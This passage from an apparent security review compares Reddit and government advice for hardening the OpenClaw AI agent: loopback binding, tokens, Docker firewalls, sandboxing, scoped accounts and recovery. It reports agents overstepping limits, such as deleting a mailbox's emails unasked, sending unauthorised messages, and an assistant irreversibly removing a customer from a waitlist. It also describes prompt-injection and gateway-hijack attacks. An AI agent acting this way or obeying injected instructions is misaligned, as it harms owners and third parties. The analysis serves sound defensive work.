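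These documents are useful for finding omissions in community advice because they are meant to cover the whole subject, which a Reddit comment usually isn't. They are weaker evidence that any one recommendation works. Like the experts who rated general security advice, the agencies offer professional judgement, with few test results. They also borrow from each other. IMDA names Microsoft as a contributor and lists both Microsoft's post and the Chinese guide among its references. The instruction to "treat rebuild as an expected control" appears in the same words in the Microsoft and IMDA texts, so agreement between those two is closer to one opinion than to two. Microsoft also has a commercial interest, since much of its post explains how to carry out the advice with its own security products.

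The officials and the Reddit users agree on the basics. IMDA recommends narrow permissions, isolation, trusted skills, separate credentials for the agent, human approval and logs. Its network advice concentrates on controlling the agent's outgoing connections. According to The Hacker News's (2026) summary of its alert, CNCERT tells users to keep OpenClaw's management port off the internet, which is closer to what Redditors recommend.

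The official documents can also omit things that Reddit covers. None of the six items in CSA's list for individuals mentions network exposure or monitoring. The Chinese alert warns that OpenClaw may misunderstand an instruction and permanently delete important data, but the measures in The Hacker News's summary include neither backups nor approval before deletion. The alert also warns about prompt injection, but the summary includes no measures aimed specifically at it.

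The joint guidance from the six agencies does treat injection separately. It recommends filters for malicious instructions and checks on everything that enters the agent, but says these controls only partly reduce the risk. Microsoft advises assuming that an agent which browses the web and installs extensions will eventually process something malicious, and concentrating on containing the damage and recovering from it. If that is right, the lack of an injection strategy on Reddit is less of a failing than it looks, but the lack of a recovery strategy is more serious.

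### What the officials add

The table compares the three official texts that are most relevant to an OpenClaw owner on the subjects that the seven strategies don't name.

| Subject | Microsoft's five-point minimum | IMDA's case study | CSA's list for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating OpenClaw | No | Yes | Yes |
| Making backups | Yes | Partly (restoring a saved disk image) | No |
| Rebuilding after a break-in | Yes | Yes | No (organisations only) |
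| Testing the protections | No | Yes | No (organisations only) |

**Updating** matters because of the number of known flaws. IMDA cites a database that listed more than 400 published vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw by late April 2026, over ten of them critical. Pirch and colleagues give a much lower count, so the total evidently varies by source, but both numbers are large for software that was then about five months old. Of the 180 GitHub issues in the York study, 137 were closed when the team collected them. Issues can be closed without being fixed, and any fix protects only the owners who install it.

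**Backups** help even when there is no attacker. The guide for non-technical users describes an owner who asks OpenClaw to organise and archive old email. The agent decides many of the messages have expired and deletes them without asking. Narrow permissions might not prevent this, because an agent that tidies a mailbox may well need permission to delete. A copy of the mailbox would let the owner undo the mistake.

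**Recovery** is the most complicated of the missing subjects. One Reddit user in the York study connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram and found that it was sending messages without permission. If an owner in this position suspects an intruder, restarting the agent may achieve nothing because, as IMDA points out, an instruction planted in its memory survives a restart. Reinstalling it may not be enough either. Microsoft warns that an intruder can add scheduled tasks or obtain new permissions on linked online accounts, and a permission stored by the owner's email provider remains after the owner wipes the computer.

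Taken together, the advice from Microsoft and IMDA comes to roughly this sequence for a home user:

1. Stop the agent and disconnect its machine.
2. Cancel its keys and logins and issue new ones.
3. Check the linked accounts for permissions that the owner doesn't recognise.
4. Install the software again on a clean system.
5. Restore saved data from before the trouble began.

The last step depends on having the right kind of backup. Microsoft distinguishes between saving only OpenClaw's workspace folder, which leaves out the credentials, and saving its whole directory, which includes them. The full copy is more convenient, but it is more sensitive to store, and restoring it could bring back stolen keys. Even the smaller copy could bring back a planted instruction if the owner made it after the instruction was planted. The newest backup is the natural choice after a disk failure, but for this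 reason it may be the wrong one to restore after a break-in.

CSA advises only organisations on rebuilding, although an individual's agent can be compromised in the same way. The card for non-technical users has no item on rebuilding either. Of the sources here that address home users directly, hardly any cover what to do after the protections fail.

**Testing** means trying to break one's own rules. IMDA suggests asking OpenClaw to open a file or use an application that should be off limits, and checking that it can't. To test approval, an owner could ask the agent to clean up a folder and see whether it shows a preview and waits before deleting anything. Logs are also worth checking because, according to the case study, OpenClaw by default kept them in a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart. An owner who followed the Reddit advice to keep records, but never looked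 for them after a restart, could wrongly believe that they had a history.

A draft guide from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards body, includes measures for removing OpenClaw-type agents as well as installing and using them, according to MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026). The seven community strategies do not include removal, and deleting the program does not by itself cancel the keys it used.

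The agencies' largest addition to the community's advice is a limit on what people should use agents for. Most of the Reddit strategies assume that the owner will run the agent and wants to do it more safely. The six agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, and in August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals the same advice. It was responding to a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, a change it could not undo. No attacker was involved, so securing the assistant against strangers would not have helped that customer.

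IMDA tells individuals to keep OpenClaw away from financial transactions and sensitive personal data, but acknowledges that a personal assistant needs broad access to be useful. Anyone who installed OpenClaw to manage their email has already gone beyond this advice and needs to know how to reduce the risk of giving it that access.

### Where the advice conflicts

The sharpest disagreement with the community is about how to require approval. One Reddit user in the York study explains, "I ask it for confirmation before it makes any changes." IMDA warns that an agent can bypass or forget such an instruction, and recommends enforcing approval outside the prompt where possible, for example through a permission gate that blocks the action until the owner agrees. Both methods would count as "human approval" in the York study's table, although they offer quite different protection.

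The Reddit slogan on isolation is "Never run this on bare metal", meaning never directly on a physical machine. Taken literally, this would rule out a spare laptop used for nothing else, but Microsoft and IMDA both recommend a separate device as one acceptable option and are more concerned with what else is on the machine. Officials also disagree about the commenter's alternative, a container. According to CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, the Chinese guide of 22 March lists dedicated devices, virtual machines and containers as acceptable options for ordinary users. IMDA says that containers or virtual machines alone may not isolate the agent enough, because containers share the core of the host's operating system. Virtual machines run their own core, so the warning is better supported for containers.

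Advice on skills is even less consistent. The Reddit comment quoted above rejects the store completely, but the guide for non-technical users tells readers to install skills only from ClawHub, and to scan them first. IMDA would accept a skill if its code is open to inspection, a known publisher maintains it, or there is a verifiable record of how it was built. It also cites a security firm's count of 824 malicious skills on ClawHub by mid-February 2026, so being in the official store did not show that a skill was safe at that time.

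CNCERT's alert advises users to keep OpenClaw itself up to date but to turn off automatic updates for skills. This distinction is sensible because a skill that was harmless when the owner read it could become malicious in its next version. TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026) reduces the alert to four recommendations, including applying security patches promptly, but omits the exception for skills. Someone who had read only that summary might reasonably turn on automatic updates for everything, including skills.

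Official statements, like forum comments, need a date and a version. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports a Chinese alert from March, which warned that default settings left many OpenClaw systems open to any outside address and allowed remote access without a login. OpenClaw's October 2026 documentation describes safer defaults. The alert may have described older versions or particular installation methods, but an owner who reads the news report today can't tell which.

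## Advice on network exposure and login

About one in ten security suggestions that Reddit users gave each other concerned the network. Akhond and colleagues describe these as limiting public exposure, restricting incoming traffic and avoiding "unsafe default bindings", meaning default settings that let too many machines connect. Longer guides commonly include five items of this kind. All five score as correct under a stated condition for OpenClaw as of October 2026.

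| Advice item | Threat | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the gateway on loopback | Other machines connect to it directly | Nothing on the same machine passes outside traffic to the gateway |
| Reach it by SSH tunnel or private network | Strangers find the gateway that the owner uses remotely | The owner trusts every device and account with access |
| Put a reverse proxy in front | Strangers use or intercept a gateway with a public address | Something checks logins, and OpenClaw knows which proxy to trust |
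| Turn on a firewall | Other machines reach an open port | The firewall's rules also cover container traffic |
| Set a token or password | Strangers who can connect take control | The secret is long, random and private |

These verdicts rest on documentation and source code, not on tests of a fresh installation.

### Keeping the gateway on loopback

The usual loopback address is 127.0.0.1. If the gateway listens on 0.0.0.0 instead, it accepts connections on every address the machine has. On a laptop, that includes its home Wi-Fi address, and on a rented server, it usually includes a public address.

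OpenClaw owners choose between these with a setting that takes a named mode, such as "loopback" for the local address or "lan" for all of them. OpenClaw's *Configuration* page tells owners to use these names, not addresses, but some advice gets this wrong. *Enabling Global Bind for OpenClaw Gateway* (2026), an AI-generated answer on a personal site, recommends the mode "all", which does not exist. Frulloni's *OpenClaw Error*, an article about fixing an error in this setting, tells readers to enter an address followed by a port number, which is likely to cause another error.

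### Does OpenClaw listen on every address by default?

Many people believe that OpenClaw's gateway is open to the network by default. Bhardwaj, in *220,000+ OpenClaw Instances Are Exposed. Here's How to Check Yours*, writes that anyone who installs OpenClaw on a rented server and leaves the network settings alone has a public gateway. Tenten and OpenClaw Hub's *Security Checklist* also give 0.0.0.0 (all network interfaces) as the default. ClawDocs' *Security Hardening* calls it the "old default" and blames it for more than 40,000 exposed gateways. Zavodchik and Ganor (2026), researchers at the internet company Akamai, seem to assume the same in *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw*, where they list "default bindings" among the reasons that strangers could take control.

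For a regular installation, the source code contradicts them. Early versions already defaulted to loopback. An advisory in GitLab's vulnerability database, which covers versions up to 2026.2.9, and the October 2026 documentation also list loopback as the default. Some community advice gets this right, including a tutorial from Datawhale, which adds that the gateway will not start on a wider address without a login.

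The claim about the default was wrong for the plain container image in March but had become right by May. In version 2026.3.1, OpenClaw's container image also used loopback. Inside a container, loopback means the container itself, so the owner's browser on the host machine could not reach the gateway through an ordinary published port. The image's build file had a comment with a warning about this and instructions either to share the host's network or to switch to "lan" and set a login. By version 2026.5.7, a gateway that detected it was in a container listened on every address by default.

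Owners who install through OpenClaw's Docker setup script also get the wider setting. According to OpenClaw's *Docker networking, providers, and storage* page, as of September 2026 the script chose "lan" so that the control page would open in a browser on the host. Other official pages did not yet match the code that month. The configuration page still gave loopback as the default inside containers, and OpenClaw's *Network exposure* page listed loopback with no exception for containers. By October, OpenClaw had added the exception to the *Network exposure* page.

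The belief may also come from real flaws in other parts of the software. The advisory *Canvas fix* concerns a change that made standalone servers for the agent's visual pages use loopback by default. GitLab's advisory *CVE-2026-28395* (2026) describes a helper for the Chrome browser that could listen on every address if its settings contained 0.0.0.0. Some hosting instructions, such as E2B's *Quick start*, also open the gateway deliberately. A reader who saw any of these could easily conclude that the gateway itself was open by default.

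Believing that the default is 0.0.0.0 usually does little harm on a regular installation. Someone who switches to loopback because of Bhardwaj's warning is choosing a setting they already had. Frulloni also believes the default is 0.0.0.0 but advises readers to leave it alone. Readers who do so keep loopback, so they are safe only because Frulloni is wrong about the default. The website that published Frulloni's advice also published zac's *OpenClaw Security Guide*, which recommends binding to the local machine only.

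### The reported fallback

Some community reviewers have warned that a gateway set to loopback can silently switch to listening on every address. The code that chose the address did fall back to 0.0.0.0 if the program could not listen on 127.0.0.1. A comment beside that code reads "extreme fallback", since a working computer can almost always use its loopback address.

*Network Security*, a third-party analysis of the code, lists the same fallback but also describes a later check. A gateway set to loopback stops with an error if it ends up with any other address. The agent then won't start, which is annoying but not dangerous. The analysis gives no version number for this check, so the warning may have been justified for earlier releases.

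The security scanner described in *ClawKeeper* (2026) is overcautious about the "loopback" setting. It reports the setting as a high-severity problem because different environments might interpret it differently, and it recommends restricting the gateway explicitly to 127.0.0.1, which is the address "loopback" already stands for. An owner who followed this recommendation by typing the address into the setting would replace a correct value with one that OpenClaw's maintainers advise against.

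### Why loopback is not enough

The owner's web browser can still reach a gateway on loopback, because it usually runs on the same machine. Every website the owner visits can run code in that browser, and in early 2026 two flaws let such code reach gateways on loopback.

The first, CVE-2026-25253, allowed a malicious link to make OpenClaw's control page leak the gateway's login token. The attacker could then command the agent through the owner's browser. Valletta Software's *OpenClaw Security in 2026* explains that the gateway accepted WebSockets, a type of long-lived connection, without checking which website had opened them. Browsers restrict many requests between unrelated sites, but they left this check to the gateway. The security company Ethiack reported the flaw on 26 January, and the maintainers corrected the code two days later. Version 2026.1.29 included the fix.

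Oasis Security found the second flaw, ClawJacked. The gateway normally limited how often someone could guess its password, but it exempted connections from the same machine. This exemption covered connections from a malicious page in the owner's browser, so the page could keep guessing. Once the page had the right password, the gateway also approved it as a trusted device without asking the owner. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.2.26.

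According to the October documentation, the gateway now limits login guesses from web pages even on loopback. The maintainers also treat the ability to connect through loopback as itself a trust boundary, because programs on the owner's computer get privileges that outside machines don't.

The advice to "keep the gateway on loopback" therefore protects against direct connections from other machines but not against these two flaws, which required an update. The update also has to be recent enough to fix both. Bhardwaj treats the two flaws as one and tells readers that version 2026.1.24-1 or later is safe, but 2026.1.24-1 itself has both flaws. Version 2026.2.1, which OpenClaw Hub recommended in early February, still has ClawJacked.

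### SSH tunnels and private networks

An owner can use the agent away from home without opening the gateway to the internet. SSH, the standard tool for logging in to a remote computer, can carry traffic from the owner's laptop through an encrypted tunnel to the server's own loopback address. The gateway can stay on loopback, and only SSH is exposed to the internet.

Using an SSH tunnel moves the risk to the SSH login. Anyone who steals the key that opens the tunnel can connect to the gateway from the server's own address. By default, OpenClaw automatically approves new devices that connect locally with valid credentials, so the gateway's token still matters.

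Tailscale connects a person's devices in a private network. Its Serve feature passes traffic from those devices to a gateway that remains on loopback, and the maintainers recommend this over opening the gateway to a whole local network. OpenClaw can also use the person's verified Tailscale identity to log them in to the control page without a token. The maintainers advise turning off this login method if the owner doesn't trust the software running on the gateway's machine.

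A guide that only recommends "Tailscale" leaves out an important choice, because Tailscale can also make a service available to the public internet through a feature called Funnel. OpenClaw requires a login for Funnel, but a reader who picks it by mistake still lets strangers reach the gateway, which the advice was meant to prevent.

Encryption is another reason to prefer a tunnel or private network to a plain connection over Wi-Fi. OSV's *GHSA-83f3-hh45-vfw9* (2026) reports that before version 2026.4.2, OpenClaw's Android app could send stored gateway credentials over an unencrypted connection. Anyone watching the traffic on a shared network could have read them.

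### Reverse proxies

A reverse proxy is a program, such as nginx or Caddy, that receives visitors' connections and passes them on to another program. It can encrypt traffic and, separately, require visitors to log in before they reach the gateway. If it only encrypts traffic, strangers can still reach the gateway's own login over an encrypted connection.

A proxy on the same machine as the gateway can also make remote visitors appear local, because their connections reach the gateway through the proxy. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) describes how OpenClaw's connection to BlueBubbles, a program for iMessage, used to treat any request from a local address as already logged in. If the owner had a proxy on that machine, outsiders could skip the password and send the agent fake messages. The affected set-ups included those using nginx, Cloudflare Tunnel and Tailscale Serve, common products that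 guides recommend for remote access.

Proxies attach the visitor's real address to each request. The gateway should accept that address only if it comes from a proxy the owner has listed as trusted. The proxy must also discard any address the visitor supplied, because the visitor could fake it. OpenClaw's documentation shows the correct nginx setting beside an incorrect one that keeps the visitor-supplied address.

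As of October 2026, if an owner forgets to list a local proxy, anyone who tries to log in through it with a token or password gets an error. This is much safer than treating every visitor as local, but it tempts owners to try anything that makes the error go away. Login trouble is common. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 73,093 first-person Reddit posts and comments about OpenClaw, and 11.6% concerned installing the agent, logging in or getting it ready to use.

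Bhardwaj advises readers who get connection errors behind a proxy to turn on three settings that relax OpenClaw's checks, two of which have "dangerously" in their names. He says they are safe if the proxy handles logins, but his instructions for the proxy cover only encryption. One of the three no longer does anything and is scored as out of date. Another, scored as harmful, weakens the check on which websites may connect to the gateway, the type of check that was missing in CVE-2026-25253. The documented alternative is to list the web addresses from which the owner will open the control page.

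### Firewalls and Docker

A firewall blocks network traffic according to rules. Even if the gateway is listening on every address, a rule can block outside connections to its port. Many guides for Linux servers recommend UFW, a simple firewall tool that comes with Ubuntu.

Docker, the most common software for running containers, can bypass those rules. A container has its own network, so the owner usually "publishes" a port, which tells Docker to pass traffic from a port on the host to one inside the container. Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* page warns that this is insecure by default, because it makes the port available to the outside world as well as to the host. UFW doesn't stop the traffic because Docker diverts it before it reaches UFW's rules. Docker describes the two programs as incompatible for this reason.

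The owner of a rented server could therefore follow a guide, block everything with UFW, and still have a gateway that anyone on the internet can reach. Frulloni's Docker example publishes the port in this open form. The Docker note on OpenClaw's own configuration page uses the same form to explain why loopback doesn't work inside a container, then tells owners to listen on all addresses. The note requires a login but doesn't mention the firewall.

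Some guides do warn about this. *Secure Deployment in Docker* adds rules to a list that Docker checks before letting traffic through. OpenClaw's maintainers recommend the same approach and publish sample rules. These block most internet traffic but allow private addresses, so another device on the same home network could still connect. The owner also needs a second set of rules for IPv6, the newer type of internet address.

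Publishing the port only on the host's loopback address is simpler. The gateway can then listen on every address inside the container, but only the host can reach the published port. An owner elsewhere can connect through an SSH tunnel. This needs Docker 28.0.0 or later, because in earlier versions machines on the same local network could sometimes reach such ports. On a rented server, zac suggests also using the hosting provider's firewall, which Docker's rules can't override because it filters traffic before it reaches the server.

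The reliable way to check which ports are exposed is to scan the server's public address from another network. OpenClaw's maintainers tell owners that the scan should show only the ports they opened on purpose. Bhardwaj also recommends an outside scan and says that an "open" result for the gateway's port means it is public. Both get two points for checkability, and a reader who ran the scan would discover Bhardwaj's mistake about the default.

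### Tokens and passwords

By default, OpenClaw's gateway requires a shared secret to connect, and setup creates a random token for this, even on loopback. Advice to turn on a token is still correct, but setup has already done this for most new owners in late 2026, so advice not to turn it off would be more useful.

The secret's length matters most when somebody can guess without limit. Suppose an owner picks a six-digit number, which has a million possibilities. With the limits in OpenClaw's sample configuration, ten wrong guesses lock out an address for five minutes. At that rate an attacker using one address gets at most about 2,880 guesses a day and needs around 174 days on average:

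500,000 / 2,880 ≈ 174

At 1,000 guesses a second with no limit, the average time falls to 500 seconds, a little over eight minutes. The random token that the maintainers suggest has 64 characters and 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so guessing it is impractical at any speed. ClawJacked was therefore mainly a danger to owners who had chosen a weak password. A long token did not protect against CVE-2026-25253, which let attackers steal the token.

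A token also gives no protection once it is public. The AI-generated answer about the mode "all" repeats the questioner's configuration, including what appears to be a complete working token. If the owner does not supply a token, E2B's example uses a fixed one printed in the instructions. The example also opens the gateway to every address. OpenClaw now rejects some well-known placeholder tokens at startup, and its built-in audit command warns about tokens shorter than 24 characters.

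Guides should also explain what the gateway's shared token allows. Anyone who has it can use the gateway's web interfaces with the owner's full powers, so giving it to a friend who only wants to ask the agent a question is a bad idea. An owner who has shared or leaked the token should replace it and confirm that the old one no longer works.

### How many gateways are exposed?

Guides often begin with an alarming count of OpenClaw gateways on the public internet. Most of these counts come from services such as Shodan and Censys, which contact public IP addresses and record the responses. Researchers then search the records for signs of OpenClaw, such as its usual port or the title of its control page.

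| Count | Who made it | When | Stated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | SOCRadar | January 2026 | Shodan and Censys searches |
| Over 21,000 | Censys | Early 2026 | Censys's own tracking |
| Over 28,000 | SecurityScorecard | February 2026 | Internet scan |
| Over 30,000 | Unnamed researchers | Early 2026 | None given |
| 42,665 | JFrog | February 2026 | Shodan search |
| 135,000 | SecurityScorecard | February 2026 or later | Internet scan |
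| Over 220,000 | Penligent | February 2026 or later | Internet scan |

Owners got nearly all of these figures second-hand. The SOCRadar count appears in the community advisory *Security Risk*, the 30,000 figure in zac's guide, and the 42,665 figure in ClawDocs. Bhardwaj cites Censys, Penligent and SecurityScorecard's larger figure, and notes that the numbers vary with the method. Censys's count grew from 1,000 to more than 21,000 within a week, so the date matters too. Scans can also count a machine twice if its address changes, or include systems that have since gone offline. Differences between the figures in the table therefore don't simply reflect growth.

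The counts also don't show why the gateways were exposed. ClawDocs blames the old default, but *Security Risk* says the default is loopback and blames owners who changed it to connect from elsewhere. The source code supports the second explanation for regular installations. Published container ports and hosting templates are other likely causes. According to zac, loopback would have prevented most of the 30,000 cases. That is plausible, but nobody can confirm it without knowing how each owner installed the software.

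An exposed gateway is one that responds to requests from the internet. It may still require a strong token, and the scan doesn't show whether anyone has broken in. Some of the machines may be decoys that researchers set up to observe attackers. ClawDocs adds that 93.4% of the 42,665 had "critical authentication bypasses". This could mean that researchers got past the login on those machines or that the machines reported a version with a known flaw. The second would show only that an attack might work.

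## Advice on isolation, permissions and stored credentials

An agent may still misunderstand a request or obey a hostile email even if strangers cannot reach its gateway. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk from the company's own agents into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Advice on isolation, permissions and credentials is mostly about limiting that damage.

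An agent can damage the machine it runs on, for example by deleting files. It can also misuse the accounts, messages and data its owner lets it access. Most advice helps with only one of these risks. The verdicts below are for OpenClaw in autumn 2026 and are based mainly on its documentation.

| Advice item | Damage to the owner's computer | Misuse of accounts and data the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|
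| Run the agent in a container or virtual machine | Correct if the owner shares few folders with it and gives it no control over Docker | Ineffective |
| Buy a separate computer | Correct if it can't log in to the owner's other machines | Ineffective |
| Rent a server | Correct if it can't log in to the owner's other machines | Ineffective |
| Turn on the sandbox | Correct if it covers every session and the software is up to date | Ineffective for anything the agent does through the gateway |
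| Give the agent its own accounts | Ineffective | Correct if the owner doesn't connect them to everything |
| Use narrow, revocable tokens | Ineffective | Correct if the agent can't find a broader one |
| Keep secrets out of plain files | Ineffective | Correct against some thefts of keys, ineffective against misuse by the agent |

### Containers, spare computers and rented servers

If an agent in a container deletes every file it can find, the owner's files outside the container survive, except those in shared folders, where the agent works on the originals. The same is true of a virtual machine, which separates the agent from the host more strongly.

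"Run it in a container" can mean two things. The owner can put all of OpenClaw in a container, which protects the rest of the computer. But the agent's commands can then read the gateway's keys, because both are in the same container. Or the owner can turn on OpenClaw's sandbox, which puts only the tools in a container and leaves the gateway and its keys outside.

Doing both creates a risk. According to OpenClaw's manual page *Sandboxing*, a gateway that runs in a container creates its Docker sandboxes through the host's Docker socket, which programs use to send commands to Docker. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) explains that a program with access to this socket can reach the host's files. An intruder who took over the gateway could therefore escape the outer container. Owners who want both layers would do better to run the gateway in a virtual machine and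 let it use Docker there.

A separate computer, often a Mac mini, is easier to understand because it doesn't contain anything the owner keeps only on their laptop. But signing it in to the owner's personal Apple account can copy their files and saved passwords to it. The agent may also be able to reach other devices on the home network.

A rented server moves the agent out of the home, but it puts copies of whatever the agent handles on a hosting company's equipment and requires remote access. People who choose a home computer for privacy may get less of it than they expect. Jin and colleagues argue that privacy depends less on local hosting than on how the owner manages access, storage and extensions. Unless the language model also runs at home, its provider receives the text of every request.

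Running the agent in a virtual machine, on a Mac mini or in a data centre does not affect what it can do with an account. If it can send email from a laptop, it can send the same email from any of these.

### Turning on the sandbox

Auth0 puts the sandbox first in its checklist, so that a runaway agent "should only be able to break the small sandbox that it lives in". The post says turning it on takes a couple of lines in a settings file, which is roughly right. But Learn OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, a community tutorial, gives the single line "sandbox: true", a setting that isn't in the official manual. The manual uses a mode that can be "off", "non-main" or "all".

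OpenClaw's sandbox is "off" by default, but *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* says that since versions 2026.3.31 and 2026.4.1, commands run in the sandbox automatically if a "runtime environment" is present. Readers could easily conclude that installing Docker is enough. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, which describes the software after the August 2026 release of version 2.0, contradicts this, saying that the sandbox stays off until the owner turns it on.

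OpenClaw 2.0 now prepares code from outside contributors in a sandbox meant for untrusted code, according to the release notes, OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*. The same notes confirm that the agent's ordinary commands still run outside the sandbox by default. The October release probably didn't change that default, since the headline changes in OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* concern skills, apps and backups.

The default Docker sandbox is fairly strict once the owner turns it on. Commands in it have no network connection, cannot change the system files and do not run as an administrator. They have access to a separate working folder instead of the agent's usual one. OpenClaw also blocks the owner from sharing certain sensitive folders with the sandbox, such as the one that holds SSH keys.

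The sandbox's mode matters as much as whether it is switched on. "Non-main" leaves the agent's main session, normally the owner's private chat with it, outside the sandbox. An owner would ask for a summary of the morning's email there, so a hostile message in the inbox would reach an agent whose commands run directly on the machine. "All" sandboxes that session too, but a feature for "elevated" commands can still run them outside the sandbox, and the gateway always stays outside.

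The sandbox does little to protect accounts because the gateway, which holds the connections to chat apps, is outside it. An agent whose commands have no network access can still message the owner's contacts. Some skills also need internet access and a key to work. To use a mail skill of this kind in the sandbox, the owner has to open the network and supply the key, which gives a manipulated agent both the mailbox and a way to send its contents elsewhere.

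The guide for non-technical users therefore promises too much in its heading, "Enable sandbox isolation to block injection attacks". The sandbox doesn't stop the model from reading a hostile instruction or treating it as legitimate. The guide later acknowledges that a sandboxed agent can still misuse anything within its reach, and sensibly advises keeping private files and credentials out of the sandbox. theagentstack describes the problem better in *OpenClaw Architecture*, arguing that the risk comes from the powerful tools the agent may still have after reading a strange email, not from the email's arrival.

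OpenClaw's maintainers call the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary", and its history supports them. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* found that the early version relied entirely on Docker's defaults. OpenClaw later added nearly 700 lines of code, largely to reject dangerous settings. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-28468*, a sandbox browser component accepted requests without a login until version 2026.2.14. Until version 2026.3.11, a restricted helper agent in the sandbox could also interfere with others that had wider permissions, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-32915* (2026). Advice to turn on the sandbox should therefore include advice to update OpenClaw.

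The word "sandbox" also means different things in different products. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the sandbox covers shell commands but not the tools that read and edit files, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. OpenClaw's sandbox covers both. In a policy that OpenClaw quotes, the maintainers of Hermes Agent call the operating system "the only security boundary" against a hostile model.

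### A test of the workspace

In one test, an OpenClaw agent read, changed and deleted files outside its workspace, the folder where it normally keeps its files, and ran commands on the host. It refused one request to create a file outside the workspace. Many owners assume that the agent can touch only this folder. Parvez Mohammed of Techlatest.net published the test on the blogging site Medium in October 2026. According to ClawBeat's AI-generated summary, *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026), the test used OpenClaw 2026.9.3 on a Mac mini, with a small Qwen model running on the same machine.

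OpenClaw's built-in security audit had already flagged the cause, an agent with web access and no sandbox, as critical. The result is how the software is designed to work, although ClawBeat's summary calls it a critical vulnerability. OpenClaw Playbook, a commercial guide, correctly tells readers that the workspace is only the default folder unless they turn on sandboxing.

This was one person's test with one set-up. The summary names two Qwen models, so it is unclear which produced the results. Another model might have refused more or fewer requests. But according to both the documentation and the test, the workspace is not a barrier when the sandbox is off.

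The agent refused to create a file outside the workspace, but it could delete files there, so it could probably have created one too. The model may simply have declined. An owner who had tried only that request might have concluded that the agent was confined to the workspace. Running the command "openclaw sandbox explain" is more reliable, because it reports the settings actually in force and doesn't depend on how the model responds.

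### The agent's own accounts and tokens

A token is a string of characters that lets a program use an account without its password. Reddit users in the study by Akhond and colleagues advise against tokens with full access and recommend ones limited to a task. This addresses the risk that containers don't, because the service that accepts the token enforces the limit. If GitHub has issued a token that can't delete a project, a hostile email can't make the agent delete the project with that token.

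Researchers recommend narrower permissions than most services offer. Jin and colleagues suggest that an agent replying to one email should be able only to read that message and its thread and to reply. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) proposes tokens that expire and work for only one task, so that permission to read files for one job can't carry over to the next. But permission to read email usually covers the whole mailbox. Where it does, an owner can't follow this advice, and the nearest substitute is a separate account.

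Software can add limits that the token lacks. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how the web version of Claude Code uploads code to GitHub. A separate program checks that the upload is going to the permitted branch (a parallel copy of the project) before attaching the real token.

OpenClaw has many permission settings of its own, and they are easy to get wrong. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) notes that they apply at four levels (global, agent, session and tool), with complicated rules about which takes precedence. An automatic audit may miss a mistake because the settings are valid but not what the owner intended. Version 2.0 added a simpler setting that gives each session read-only, guarded, workspace or full access, but sessions from before the upgrade keep their old permissions until somebody changes them.

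### One Mac mini, set up in two ways

Suppose a woman buys a Mac mini for her agent and uses it for nothing else. She wants the agent to handle her email and fix bugs in her website's code, which is on GitHub. She signs the agent in to her main email account and gives it a GitHub token with full access to her projects.

She then changes the set-up by giving the agent its own email address, to which she forwards only the messages she wants it to handle. The agent also gets its own GitHub account and a token that lets it open pull requests, which are proposed changes that take effect only if she accepts them. The sandbox is off in both cases.

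| What goes wrong | Main email account and full token | Separate accounts and narrow token |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes every file it can find | She loses what is on the Mac mini, but her laptop is safe | The same |
| A hostile email tells the agent to forward her messages | It can send years of mail to a stranger | It can send only what she has forwarded to it |
| The agent writes to her contacts | The message comes from her address | The message comes from the agent's address |
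| A hostile instruction tells the agent to alter her website | It can change the code at once | It can propose a change, which she can reject |
| Somebody steals the agent's logins | They can read her mail and use it to reset her other passwords | She cancels the agent's logins and keeps her own |

The Mac mini makes no difference to the last four rows. Handing over her main account is particularly dangerous because other services send their password-reset links there. Buying a computer and then signing it in to that account addresses only the smaller risk.

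The second set-up also has conditions. If she automatically forwards all her mail to the agent, it will receive the reset links too. On GitHub, a token that can upload a new branch can generally write to existing ones, so she also has to protect the main branch and make sure the agent's account can't remove that protection. If the project is public, the agent could still publish private information in the text of a pull request.

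A second account is also less convenient because the agent can no longer search her old mail or reply in her name, which may be what she wanted it for. She could have it write drafts and then send them herself.

The dedicated machine does help with saved logins. OpenClaw 2.0 lets each agent have its own GitHub identity, but Git, the program that uploads the code, finds its login separately. On the woman's everyday laptop, Git might upload the agent's work with her saved login. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* also reports that the guided setup now searches the computer for existing logins to AI services. A new Mac mini has no existing logins to find unless she adds some.

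### Keeping keys out of plain files

Advice on storing keys conflicts more than advice on limiting them. The hosting company LumaDock recommends storing them in a plain text file called .env in OpenClaw's folder, with permissions that let only the file's owner read it. Auth0 complains in *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* that every skill can read the one plaintext file where OpenClaw keeps its keys, and says thieves targeted that file through malicious skills.

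They are concerned with different readers of the file. LumaDock's permissions keep out other people's accounts on the same computer, but not the agent, which normally runs under the account that owns the file. The advice is correct for stopping a housemate with a separate login, but it doesn't stop a malicious skill running outside the sandbox.

Encryption has a similar limit. OpenClaw recommends encrypting the whole disk, which protects the keys if somebody steals the Mac mini while it is switched off, but the disk is unlocked while the agent is running, so programs can read the files. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, suggests using the operating system's password store. That is better than a text file, but an agent that can fetch a key from the store can still misuse that key.

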